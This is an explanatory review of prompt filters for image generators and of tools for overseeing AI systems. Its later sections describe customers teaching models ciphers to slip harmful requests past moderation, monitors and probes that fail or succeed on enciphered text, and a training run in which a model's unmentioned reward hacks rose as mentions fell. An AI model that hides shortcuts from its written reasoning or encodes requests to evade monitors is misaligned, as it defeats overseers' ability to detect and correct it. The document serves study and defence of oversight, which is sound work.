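An operator may still want to block a prompt whose picture turned out to be harmless, because the same prompt could produce a forbidden picture next time. InGuard's labels are based on only one picture per prompt from each model. Generating, say, 20 pictures for each prompt and recording the share that broke the rules would give better labels. A classifier trained on those shares would estimate a prompt's risk in the generator it protects. The labels would take much more computation to produce, and they would apply only to that generator.

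### Inherited blind spots

An embedding-level filter can't use a distinction that the encoder has lost. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that OMNIGUARD may miss harm in languages that the underlying model handles poorly. They compared the filter's accuracy in each language with Llama's accuracy at telling positive sentences from negative ones, and found that the two were generally, but loosely, correlated. In some languages, the filter detected harm fairly well even though Llama's sentiment accuracy was near chance.

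A good reply to this objection is that if the encoder has lost the distinction, the image model can't act on it either. The filter is therefore weakest where the model is least able to produce unsafe pictures. Leng and colleagues' Chinese prompts, for example, produced none in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

This reply only works if the filter uses everything the model uses. SafeGuider reads one vector out of 77, which is reasonable for early versions of Stable Diffusion because they depend heavily on the end-of-text vector. But Spingarn and colleagues found that newer generators need little more than each word's identity and position, so the image model may respond to a word that has little influence on the summary vector. InGuard's average over all tokens includes every word, but dilutes each one in a long prompt. OMNIGUARD has a similar weakness, since a language model continues to process the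 request after layer 57.

The reply also fails when the image model has information that the encoder lacks. An encoder trained only on text may encode little about a cartoon character beyond the name, while the image model has learned what the character looks like. The filter then has to learn from its own training examples that the name is restricted. InGuard's classifier covers five such characters, and adding a sixth would require new examples and more training.

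Latent Guard's list is more flexible in principle, but adding a name helps only if the encoder relates it to other descriptions of the character. An ordinary word list catches exact names with less computation. Liu and colleagues recommend running one before Latent Guard and checking the finished image afterwards.

### New encoders and closed models

A filter trained on one encoder's vectors generally won't work on another's, because the same position can represent different things in the two encoders' vectors. Qiu and colleagues could move their sanitizer between Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 without retraining because those versions use the same encoder. Qi and colleagues had to shorten the vectors of FLUX.1's T5 encoder from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and retrain their classifier to cover that encoder.

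Retraining is quick, taking about half an hour on one graphics card for Latent Guard and an hour for the sanitizer. But the operator must also choose new thresholds and repeat the tests, and the results may get worse. When Liu and colleagues retrained Latent Guard for the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1, its accuracy on synonyms for new concepts fell from 82% to 77%. *InGuard* uses a separate classifier and separate settings for each of its five generators.

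Qi and colleagues suggest avoiding this work by running CLIP alongside a generator that uses another encoder. The filter would then need no changes, but it would lose its main advantage. The vectors it reads would no longer guide the picture, so it would be an ordinary text classifier that uses CLIP.

Embedding-level filters also require access to the model's internal vectors. A company that runs its own model has this access, and so does anyone using an openly released one. A business that uses a closed model through an API usually receives only the finished text or picture, so it can't add such a filter or check how well the provider's filter works.

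## The three kinds of filter compared on the same prompts

A filter's error rates depend heavily on the test prompts, so results from separate tests are weak evidence of which filter is better. A fair comparison requires running every filter on the same harmful and harmless prompts and reporting both error rates. Few studies do this, and the researchers running the test have often developed one of the filters.

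### Latent Guard, a word list and a language model

In 2024, Liu and colleagues introduced Latent Guard, which checks the encoder's vectors for forbidden concepts, and compared it with the other two kinds of filter. Their keyword filter searched each prompt for the same concepts by substring matching. They used a language model with 7 billion parameters instead of a trained text classifier, and asked it to judge whether each prompt was unsafe.

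The harmful prompts came in three versions. Explicit prompts named the concept, synonym prompts used another word for it, and optimised prompts contained text that a search had chosen because CLIP encodes it similarly. Half of each test set was harmless, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Liu and colleagues had trained Latent Guard on the familiar concepts but not on the new ones, which they added to both lists before the test.

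| Prompts | Word list | Language model | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar concepts, explicit | 0.805 | 0.747 | 0.868 |
| Familiar concepts, synonym | 0.549 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| Familiar concepts, optimised | 0.587 | 0.867 | 0.829 |
| New concepts, explicit | 0.895 | 0.746 | 0.867 |
| New concepts, synonym | 0.482 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
| New concepts, optimised | 0.494 | 0.862 | 0.819 |

Accuracy combines both kinds of error, but we can still work out how much detection changed between tests. When half the prompts are harmless:

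accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

The explicit and synonym tests used the same harmless prompts, so each filter's false alarm rate was the same in both, and its detection rate changed by twice the difference in accuracy. For familiar concepts, the word list's detection rate fell by 51 percentage points when synonyms replaced the listed words, while Latent Guard's fell by 8 points and the language model's rose by 3. For new concepts, the word list's detection rate fell by 83 points. Its accuracy on those synonyms was 0.482, so it flagged harmful prompts slightly less often than harmless ones.

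When prompts named a new concept directly, however, the word list was more accurate than either of the other filters.

Latent Guard had an advantage in this test because the same language model wrote its training prompts and the test prompts. On two outside collections, its lead over the language-model filter was small, at 0.794 to 0.752 and 0.701 to 0.650. Even this lead may overstate Latent Guard's advantage, because Liu and colleagues chose a new threshold for it on each collection, while the language-model filter had no threshold to adjust. A current language model would probably do better than the one they used, though it would still need much more computation than Latent Guard.

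The comparison also included pictures generated from the prompts that each filter allowed in one of the outside collections. With blocked prompts counted as safe, automatic detectors flagged 31.5% of the results for the word list, 13.8% for the language model and 2.9% for Latent Guard. Latent Guard's lead looks much larger on this measure, but the measure ignores false alarms.

### Low miss rates that come from blocking almost everything

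In 2025, Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider, which scores CLIP's end-of-text vector, against several other filters. One was GuardT2I, which translates the encoder's vectors back into words, and the others in the table are text classifiers. The table's harmful prompts come from I2P, and its harmless ones are photo captions from Conceptual Captions and COCO.

| Filter | Sexual prompts missed | Other harmful prompts missed | Conceptual Captions let through | COCO captions let through |
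|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Microsoft Azure | 82% | 85% | 98% | 99.9% |
| AWS Comprehend | 85% | 89% | 96% | 98.8% |
| NSFW text classifier | 25% | 48% | 71% | 65% |
| GuardT2I | 25% | 34% | 27% | 52% |
| SafeGuider | 5.5% | 1.4% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

GuardT2I missed far fewer harmful prompts than the three commercial services, but it did little to separate harmful prompts from the Conceptual Captions. It flagged 75% of the sexual prompts, 66% of the other harmful ones and 73% of the Conceptual Captions.

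SafeGuider did well on both measures, and neither I2P nor COCO was part of its training data. However, the COCO prompts are photo captions, which are easy to recognise as harmless.

The commercial services' miss rates also overstate how many forbidden pictures would result. Qi and colleagues counted every I2P prompt that passed a text filter as a miss, whatever picture it led to. When Zhang and colleagues gave I2P prompts to eight generators, automatic detectors flagged only 32% of the pictures. For sexual prompts from I2P, *InGuard* reports rates of 3% to 16% on five current generators. For an operator who cares only about the picture, blocking some of the "missed" prompts would therefore have been a false alarm.

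### The same requests in five dialects

An August 2026 audit, *Not Safe for All*, tested whether filters treat the same request differently when the user writes in another dialect. It covered the NSFW text classifier, Latent Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API, but no word list.

The researchers began with 4,616 prompts in standard American English. Of these, 2,216 were harmful prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt, the collection by Zhang and colleagues, and 2,400 were harmless COCO captions that a language model had expanded into detailed image prompts. GPT-5.4 then rewrote every prompt in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, which produced 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with its original.

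Another language model translated the dialect prompts back into standard English to test whether the rewriting had preserved their content. An automatic judge gave 95% of these back-translations the same harm rating as the original prompt. No native speakers checked the dialect versions, so the prompts may exaggerate some features or sound unnatural.

Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate:

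| Variety of English | NSFW text classifier | Latent Guard | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% / 15.6% | 37.3% / 3.8% | 30.0% / 0.2% |
| African American | 88.1% / 32.4% | 52.4% / 8.1% | 26.9% / 0.1% |
| Chicano | 76.1% / 43.8% | 45.2% / 2.8% | 28.2% / 0.2% |
| Singaporean | 74.1% / 21.3% | 41.9% / 8.6% | 28.5% / 0.3% |
| Indian | 69.4% / 15.7% | 34.6% / 1.3% | 29.8% / 0.2% |
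| Jamaican | 73.2% / 8.0% | 41.7% / 6.5% | 25.4% / 0.2% |

The NSFW classifier mostly flagged more prompts in dialect. In African American English, its detection and false alarm rates both rose by about 17 points, as they might with a lower threshold. The result was worse in Chicano English, where the false alarm rate rose by 28 points and the detection rate by less than 5. A harmless prompt about a passenger train scored 0.15 in standard English and 0.93 in Chicano English, where the train's lights were "all glowing and stuff". The classifier may be responding to casual wording, because it learned to flag "unprofessional" Reddit posts.

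OpenAI's filter made the opposite error. It almost never flagged harmless prompts in any variety, but it caught fewer harmful ones in dialect, especially in Jamaican English. Detection also fell outside English, from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic.

Latent Guard's higher detection rates in dialect suggest that it responds to a prompt's wording as well as its subject. *Not Safe for All* describes these increases as over-flagging, but flagging a harmful prompt is not in itself an error. Latent Guard's false alarm rate also more than doubled in African American and Singaporean English, though it fell in Chicano and Indian English.

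### Typos as a control

A filter might react to any unfamiliar text, not just dialect. To test this, the researchers added random typos to each standard prompt until its distance from the original, measured with CLIP, matched that of the dialect version. They made five typo versions of each prompt and subtracted the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect.

Typos had almost no effect on the NSFW classifier's false alarms. In Chicano English, the false alarm rate rose by 28.2 points with dialect but fell by 0.1 points with typos. In African American English, detection rose by 16.5 points with dialect but fell by 3.8 points with typos. Unfamiliar spelling alone therefore can't explain this classifier's behaviour.

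The control supports the audit's conclusion less strongly for the other two filters. Typos raised Latent Guard's false alarm rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, more than the dialect did in three of the five cases. OpenAI's detection rate fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English, but matching typos lowered it by 2.8 points, so more than half of that drop may have little to do with dialect.

The researchers also matched the typos using CLIP, which neither the NSFW classifier nor, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the Moderation API uses. A typo and a dialect phrase can be equally far from the original in CLIP's vectors but at very different distances from it in another encoder's. Typos also don't make a sentence sound casual, so a useful extra control would be informal standard English, with phrases like "and stuff" that aren't specific to any dialect. If the classifier flagged those prompts just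 as often, the cause would be informality, although speakers whose dialect it treats as informal would still have more of their prompts flagged.

### What the generator drew

The researchers gave the same prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards, starting each pair of pictures from the same random noise. Scores from two automatic detectors changed little between standard English and the dialects. The largest change was for harmless Jamaican prompts, where the average score for unsafe content rose from 6.7 to 8.6 on a scale that goes up to 500.

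The pictures in each pair also showed similar things. For harmless prompts, their average CLIP similarity was 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.65 for pictures from different prompts in the same category. The match was weaker for harmful Jamaican prompts (0.72, compared with 0.58), probably because the generator couldn't interpret some of the words.

So the encoder meaning stayed much the same in most cases while the filters' verdicts changed. Even Latent Guard, which reads vectors from the same encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses, responded to differences that hardly affected the picture.

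The audit also tested two safeguards that change how the model generates the picture instead of blocking the prompt. PromptGuard adds trained vectors to those that represent the prompt. It made the picture match the request noticeably less well for 20% of harmless prompts in standard English, 47% in Jamaican English and 50% in Chicano English. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture away from unsafe content as it forms, noticeably weakened the match for less than 1% of harmless prompts in every variety, but it had fewer opportunities to treat dialects differently because it changes little. It also removed much less harm. Among pictures that one detector flagged without a safeguard, the detector still flagged 78% to 88% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 1% to 9% with PromptGuard.

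### Repairing the classifier with a few dialect examples

To test whether training data caused the problem, the researchers trained new classifiers with the same architecture as the NSFW classifier. They kept the total number of training prompts fixed and varied the share written in dialect. They divided the test prompts into 12 groups, by variety of English and by whether the prompts were harmful, and looked at the group with the lowest accuracy.

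| Training data | Accuracy in the worst group | Average gap in false alarm rate between dialects and standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 0.5% dialect | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 0.5% dialect, equal sampling of groups | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
| 1% dialect | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

The classifiers trained only on standard English averaged 95% accuracy, so an overall score could easily have hidden the problem. Equal sampling uses the few dialect examples more often during training, so that every group appears equally often. A more complicated method that also gave extra weight to the worst group barely improved the results. The figures are averages over ten runs, and the results with 0.5% dialect varied a lot between runs.

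The training set contained about 4,150 prompts, so 1% is about 42 prompts, or eight per dialect. Just these few examples nearly closed the gap, which is encouraging but also suggests that the test was easy. The balanced classifier was right almost every time, which is unusual for a safety filter. The harmless prompts were expanded photo captions full of terms like "35mm lens", while the harmful ones came from another collection with a different style. A classifier could learn to separate these styles and need only a few examples to learn that dialect is irrelevant. It would probably need many more if the harmful and harmless prompts had nearly the same wording.

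OpenAI has used a related fix for another kind of bias. According to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it added 69,000 artificial examples in which the same insulting sentence was about either a group of people or an object such as a blanket. This reduced the bias somewhat and raised an earlier model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

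### What the rates mean for 100,000 prompts

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts in standard English and 1,000 of them are harmful. With the audit's rates, the NSFW classifier would catch 0.7162 × 1,000, or 716, and wrongly flag 0.1558 × 99,000, or about 15,400. The same calculation for all three filters gives:

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms | Share of flagged prompts that are harmful |
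|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW text classifier | 716 | 284 | about 15,400 | 4% |
| Latent Guard | 373 | 627 | about 3,750 | 9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 300 | 700 | about 210 | 59% |

Replacing OpenAI's filter with the NSFW classifier would catch 416 more harmful prompts and add about 15,200 false alarms, or 37 for each additional harmful prompt caught. Replacing it with Latent Guard would add about 49 for each. Whether either ratio is acceptable depends on the harm. An operator might accept that many false alarms to block pictures that could seriously injure someone, but probably not to block cartoon characters.

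If all the prompts were in Chicano English, the NSFW classifier would catch 761 harmful prompts and wrongly flag about 43,300 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged prompts would be harmful.

### Why the rankings differ between studies

Latent Guard was the most accurate filter in several of Liu and colleagues' tests but caught only 37% of harmful prompts in the audit. Developers tend to test their own filter on prompts that resemble its training data. This can happen without any intention to mislead, because the developers' idea of a harmful prompt shapes both the training data and the test prompts.

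The results also depend on the filters' thresholds. Liu and colleagues adjusted Latent Guard's threshold for each collection, whereas the audit used the default. The audit doesn't report AUROCs for its three filters, so it can't show which one ranks prompts best. OpenAI advises developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. An operator could therefore choose stricter thresholds than the audit used, but would have to check them again whenever OpenAI updates the model.

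The benchmark may also include subjects that a filter's developers never meant it to block. Of the audit's 2,216 harmful prompts, 795 (36%) are about company logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors. OpenAI's moderation categories include none of these. If OpenAI's filter flagged none of the 795, the roughly 665 prompts it did flag would be 47% of the remaining 1,421.

Another 554 prompts describe drugs, illegal trade, theft or other crimes. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers advice on how to commit such acts, not pictures of them. If these prompts are also excluded, the detection rate could be as high as 77%, but it is probably lower because the filter likely flagged some of the excluded prompts. Still, the 30% figure partly reflects differences between OpenAI's policy and the benchmark's.

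A filter can also be much better at some categories within its policy than at others. On OpenAI's own test data, the moderation model scored 0.95 for sexual content and 0.64 for threatening harassment, on a measure of how well it ranks prompts, where 1 is perfect. A benchmark of mostly sexual prompts would therefore make the model look better than one with a broad mix.

The wording of harmless prompts affects how often a filter flags them, even when they come from the same source. The NSFW classifier flagged 35% of COCO captions in Qi and colleagues' test but 16% of the expanded COCO captions in the audit. The two studies used different samples, but the photographic terms in the expanded captions may also have made them less similar to Reddit posts.

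### Matching the filter to the purpose

A word list is the best choice for names and other fixed strings. Zhang and colleagues tested filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by counting how many harmful prompts still produced a forbidden picture in at least one of two attempts:

| Category | No filter | Word list | NSFW text classifier | Word list, classifier and two image filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
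| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% | 2.3% |
| Cartoon characters | 82.6% | 3.0% | 58.8% | 3.0% |
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Theft and robbery | 72.7% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Average of all 14 categories | 79.0% | 11.9% | 24.7% | 8.9% |

The paper gives the classifier's average as 17.0%, but the classifier's 14 category figures average 24.7%. An operator should expect worse results from a word list than the paper reports, because the list's words came from the test prompts and the test didn't measure false alarms. But the word list beat the classifier by so much on logos that a list of company names would probably still do better than the classifier there.

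A text classifier is more useful when people can describe a forbidden subject in many ways. If the operator wants to block prompts automatically, a low false alarm rate matters most, which favours a filter like OpenAI's despite the harmful prompts it misses. A classifier that flags more prompts, such as the NSFW classifier, is better suited to selecting prompts for review. In the example above, it would send about 16,100 of the 100,000 prompts to a language model or a human reviewer. That would save 84% of the reviewing, but the 284 harmful prompts it missed would never be reviewed.

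An embedding-level filter makes most sense for an operator who runs the generator and needs to catch synonyms without much added computation. Latent Guard's results in the audit suggest that such an operator should set the threshold using prompts from actual users, including those who write in other dialects.

### What layering gains

Suppose an operator blocks every prompt that either OpenAI's filter or Latent Guard flags. If the two filters' errors were unrelated, the combined rates would be:

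detection rate = 1 − (1 − 0.300) × (1 − 0.373) = 56%

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − 0.0021) × (1 − 0.0379) = 4.0%

Blocking every prompt that either filter flags would catch about 561 harmful prompts among the 100,000 and raise about 3,950 false alarms. That is 188 more catches and about 200 more false alarms than Latent Guard alone, which is a worthwhile gain. Blocking only prompts that both filters flag would reduce the false alarms to about eight, but also the catches to 112.

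In practice, filters often miss the same prompts, so the gain is usually smaller. In Zhang and colleagues' results, combining four filters reduced the share of theft prompts that produced a forbidden picture from 5.3% with the word list alone to 0.8%, but for logos, adding the other three filters to the word list brought no improvement. An operator can therefore learn more from checking which prompts each filter misses than from comparing overall scores.

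Layers can also work at different stages of generation, as in *InGuard*. The paper compares its system with a conventional combination of a separate text classifier and a check on the finished picture, using five current generators. InGuard produced safe results at least as often as the conventional filters, while blocking or noticeably altering 57.5% to 73.5% fewer harmless requests. When it stopped a picture partway through, it skipped at least half of the generation steps. The benchmark was the developers' own, so an independent test could find a smaller advantage.

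## What the gap implies for overseeing more capable systems

People who oversee AI systems also rely on reading. They check a system's instructions, its training data and the reasoning it writes down, and they infer from these texts what it will do. The gap between human-readable meaning and encoder meaning suggests an argument that such checks will become less reliable as systems improve:

1. Overseers judge a text by what it says to them.
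2. The system acts on its own representation of the text.
3. A more capable system can read more kinds of text than its overseers can.
4. Overseers' approval of a text is therefore weaker evidence about what the system will do.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose 1% of the texts given to a system would lead it to do something harmful, and an overseer approves 95% of the harmless texts and 5% of the harmful ones. The harmful share of the approved texts is:

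0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 1,900

Suppose the system learns a code that the overseer doesn't know, and a fifth of the harmful texts are in that code. The overseer judges the texts it can read as well as before, but it takes the coded ones for meaningless noise and approves 95% of them. Its approval rate for harmful texts rises to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23%, and about 1 in 410 approved texts is harmful.

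An overseer can avoid this by rejecting everything it can't read. Approval would then mean as much as before, but the overseer would also reject a lot of harmless code and text in unfamiliar languages. Text that the overseer reads easily but misjudges is harder to catch, because nothing prompts a closer look.

### Testing the premises

The first premise describes a practice that overseers can change. It is true of human reviewers and of filters that process only the written text, but not of an overseer who also measures a model's internal activations or tests its behaviour.

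The second premise is hard to dispute, since a model can act only on its own vectors. But those vectors can still produce the results a reader would expect, and for most ordinary text they do, since chatbots would otherwise be useless.

The third premise combines a claim about systems with a claim about overseers, and there is some evidence for the first. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested models of different sizes on a standard set of questions, both in plain text and in a cipher they had been taught. The larger models lost less of their ability in the cipher, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reasoned poorly in it. Even the 70-billion-parameter version couldn't learn a simplified form of RSA, a modern encryption method, though the researchers expected future models to learn more sophisticated ciphers. Models can also answer questions about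 Duan and colleagues' unreadable strings, but much of the meaning in those strings came from ordinary words that people could also pick out.

The claim about overseers is weaker, because they can use capable models too. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) tested GPT-4o as a monitor that read a newer reasoning model's written reasoning during training. GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking, which is getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. It did much better when it could read the reasoning than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The monitor didn't have to be the stronger model, because the reasoning was in plain language.

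Some abilities that matter for oversight also don't rise steadily with capability. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, discusses a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all the newer models. A model with this ability could more easily keep something out of its written reasoning, so on this measure the newer models are easier to oversee.

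As systems become more capable, the gap therefore widens for a person reading without help. For an overseer with good tools, the relevant comparison is between the system and the best available reader, which could be the system itself.

### Probes on enciphered text

A probe works on a model's internal activations, so it relies on the model's own ability to read the text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on enciphered text. They trained probes to detect dangerous biology requests from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, then enciphered the test prompts in five ways the model was unlikely to have seen before. One cipher replaces each character with its numerical code, so that "robin" becomes 114_111_98_105_110.

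The researchers ran the probes on the original model and on versions that they had taught each cipher using ordinary conversations. They didn't retrain the probes. The table shows the AUROC of the probe they designed:

| Cipher | Before the model learned it | After |
|---|---|---|
| Characters as numerical codes | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters in a new order | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Letters as grid coordinates | 0.615 | 0.971 |
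| Neighbouring letters swapped | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Letters replaced by other letters | 0.615 | 0.987 |

The same probe scored 0.999 on plain text. Three other probe designs gave similar results, scoring between 0.57 and 0.67 before the model learned the cipher and between 0.96 and 0.99 afterwards. The scores before training are a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing, perhaps because a cipher leaves clues such as prompt length.

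This is the best evidence for reading a model's internals instead of the text. A word list or a separate classifier would have to be updated for every cipher, but the probe started working when the model learned to decode the text, which is also when the text could start to affect the model's behavior. Before that, the model extracted little of the text's meaning, so the probe had little to detect.

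The probe may start to work slightly before a model can reason well in cipher, because recognising what a text is about probably takes less understanding than answering it well. The 8-billion-parameter model that reasoned poorly in cipher in the 2025 study is the same one that He and colleagues used, although the two teams trained it differently.

### What one cipher in the training data adds

The 2025 study looked at companies that let customers train a model on their own data. A customer could use such a service to teach the model a cipher and then send it harmful requests that the company's filters can't read. The researchers compared several monitors on Llama 3.1 70B, using ciphers that scramble or replace letters and ciphers that hide a message in ordinary-looking verse. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each monitor caught:

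| Monitor | Five letter ciphers | Two verse ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
| A separate frontier model reading the text | 100% | 46% and 81% |
| The customer's model judging its own input | at least 99.7% | 87% and 89% |
| Probe | 97% to 100% | 100% and 99% |

The frontier model may have scored perfectly on letter ciphers without decoding them, because it was instructed to watch for encoded content and mark anything doubtful as unsafe, and a string of numbers is plainly encoded. Verse is not plainly encoded, and the same model missed 54% of the harmful prompts in one verse cipher and 19% in the other. An overseer can therefore misjudge a text that it reads easily.

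The probe generalised poorly to ciphers when it was trained only on plain text. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data greatly improved detection, and each further family helped a little more. With the full training set, the probe caught 99.5% of harmful prompts in a cipher from a family it had never been trained on.

However, the enciphered prompts in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* were all harmful. The harmless prompts came only from models that customers might train for ordinary purposes, such as answering questions about proteins. A probe could therefore do well by learning that enciphered text is harmful, much as HaloGuard learned to treat Chinese text as suspect. That would also explain why one family of ciphers was enough for such a big jump. Ruling this out would require testing harmless enciphered prompts, which matters to any company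 whose customers have innocent reasons to use an unusual notation.

The same problem affects another finding in the study. The researchers trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts, removed the direction it used from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this hundreds of times. Each of the first 100 directions separated the prompts perfectly. The researchers concluded that a model represents harm in many directions at once, so a monitor that uses only one could miss some of it. That may be right, but if the harmful prompts are also enciphered and the harmless ones are not, we should expect many directions to separate them.

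He and colleagues' design is less open to this objection, because they seem to have enciphered harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. It's still surprising that their probes needed no ciphers in training when the earlier ones did. One possible reason is that the earlier study reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply even if the AUROC stays the same, as in the two-number Swahili example. Other possible reasons are that He and colleagues used activations from all layers instead of one, and that their training data contained other attempts to disguise harmful content.

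### Alarming words in harmless conversations

Probes that score 0.99 on these tests could still be hard to use. The plain-text score of 0.999 matches He and colleagues' results on a dataset whose harmless examples are ordinary chatbot conversations, so the cipher test probably used the same easy comparison. On closely matched prompts, Balani and Panda's probes were much weaker in Swahili and close to chance in Amharic. Nobody has published a test with closely matched prompts in cipher.

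He and colleagues tested harmless prompts with alarming words in plain English. They had a language model put 64 biological terms into innocent contexts, such as crossword clues and questions about a word's origin. A second model removed any prompt that a reasonable person might find suspicious, which left 448. Every probe did worse on these than on ordinary conversations, and so did a much larger classifier the researchers had trained for the same task.

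The researchers traced part of the problem to how earlier probes combine scores. A probe scores a conversation piece by piece as it unfolds, and many designs give most of the weight to the highest score. Suppose a harmless conversation with one alarming term gets scores of 9, 1, 1 and 1, and a harmful one gets 6, 6, 6 and 5. The harmless conversation looks worse by its highest score, but averaging the three highest scores gives it 3.7 and the harmful one 6.

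The probe built by He and colleagues averages the eight highest-scoring stretches of text, and its training penalises isolated spikes in harmless conversations. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this raised the detection rate by about 36% relative to an earlier design. The earlier probe had flagged a novelist's request for believable names for invented diseases, which the new one correctly passed. The new probe still failed on some questions about a video game in which players spread a virus, and on long professional conversations full of technical terms. Averaging doesn't help in those because the alarming words aren't isolated.

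Larger models seem to make better probes possible. He and colleagues tested their probe on chemistry prompts, using a version of the AUROC that puts more weight on low false alarm rates. The probe scored 0.762 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 0.790 on a 14-billion one and 0.805 on a 32-billion one. If this trend continues, overseers would also benefit as models become more capable, but three models from one family are a small sample.

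### Reasoning that a model writes down

Much of what overseers read is the system's own writing. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, usually in plain language, before it answers. It is still unclear whether these steps describe what the model is doing.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, reports that over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

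Suppose the model began with 100 hacks in every 1,000 solutions and the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. At the start, 89 of the hacks would be mentioned in its reasoning and 11 would not. At the end, there would be 126 hacks, with 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. An overseer who counted only the mentioned hacks would report a 10% improvement, although hacking had increased and unmentioned hacks had quadrupled.

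If a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest solution earns 3, and mentioning the shortcut carries a 6-point penalty, then the model gets 4 points for a shortcut it describes openly and 10 for one it doesn't mention. Training therefore favours the unmentioned shortcut, even if nobody intends this and the model has no plan to deceive.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

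Written reasoning was still informative at the end of the run, since it mentioned almost two thirds of the hacks. That fits with OpenAI's success in using GPT-4o as a monitor. But the value of the reasoning depends on whether the developer ever rewarded or punished its contents in training. An overseer needs to know this and can't learn it from the text alone.

### Putting hidden training effects into words

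Training data can also affect a model in ways that people can't detect by reading the data. In one example of this effect, called subliminal learning, researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. When they train a student model on this data, which contains only numbers, the student may start to name owls as its favourite animal.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried to turn such effects back into readable text. Their method, SALVE, looks for the instruction s that best accounts for the data:

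loss(s) = average of −log P(y | x, s), over all examples

Here x is a request to continue a number sequence, y is the teacher's answer, and P(y | x, s) is the probability that a model with instruction s gives that answer. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no instruction has a lower loss than the one the teacher received. This is because the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's answers and those of the model with instruction s, and this divergence can't be negative.

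That instruction is hard to find because there are so many possible texts. SALVE therefore starts by putting 128 adjustable vectors where the instruction would normally go and tuning them until the model predicts the numbers well. It then prompts the model to write out its instructions. The model's first attempt is often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the four candidates with the lowest loss at each step.

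Hu and colleagues tested this on data about four animals (cats, dogs, eagles and owls), with five runs for each. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. A simpler version of SALVE also succeeded in 18, and LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model put tuned vectors into words, succeeded in 17. Seven other methods never named the animal.

Some of those seven came close on loss. The loss was 0.523 without any instruction and 0.410 with the original one. SALVE reached 0.437, and GBDA, a method that produced gibberish, reached 0.452. But SALVE's instructions made the model name the target animal 88% of the time, compared with 9% for GBDA's. So a text can fit the data fairly well without revealing the effect that matters.

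SALVE also recovered the animal from data that hadn't changed the student's preferences. Two Llama models picked up very little of the preference under the usual training method, but picked it up when the researchers trained a different part of the network or added 16 arbitrary tokens to the student's instructions. An overseer who trains a test model on some data and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the data is harmless under every training method.

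The method also worked on real text. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of 740,000 to make models either flattering or malicious, although the pairs looked unrelated to either trait. They ran SALVE three times on each of five models, then used a language model to predict how each recovered instruction would change a model's behaviour. For nearly all the models, at least one run produced an instruction that usually led the language model to predict the trait. Instructions recovered from randomly selected pairs almost never did.

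The texts SALVE recovers also contain invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in an instruction about flattery. GuardT2I's translations of encoder vectors can also be fluent and wrong, but with SALVE anyone can measure how well a recovered instruction predicts the data. The instruction is still a single short text, so it may describe only the strongest effect in a dataset and miss a weaker one that matters more.

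### Labelling what nobody can read

Training or testing any of these tools requires labelled examples, and it isn't clear who could label text that nobody can read.

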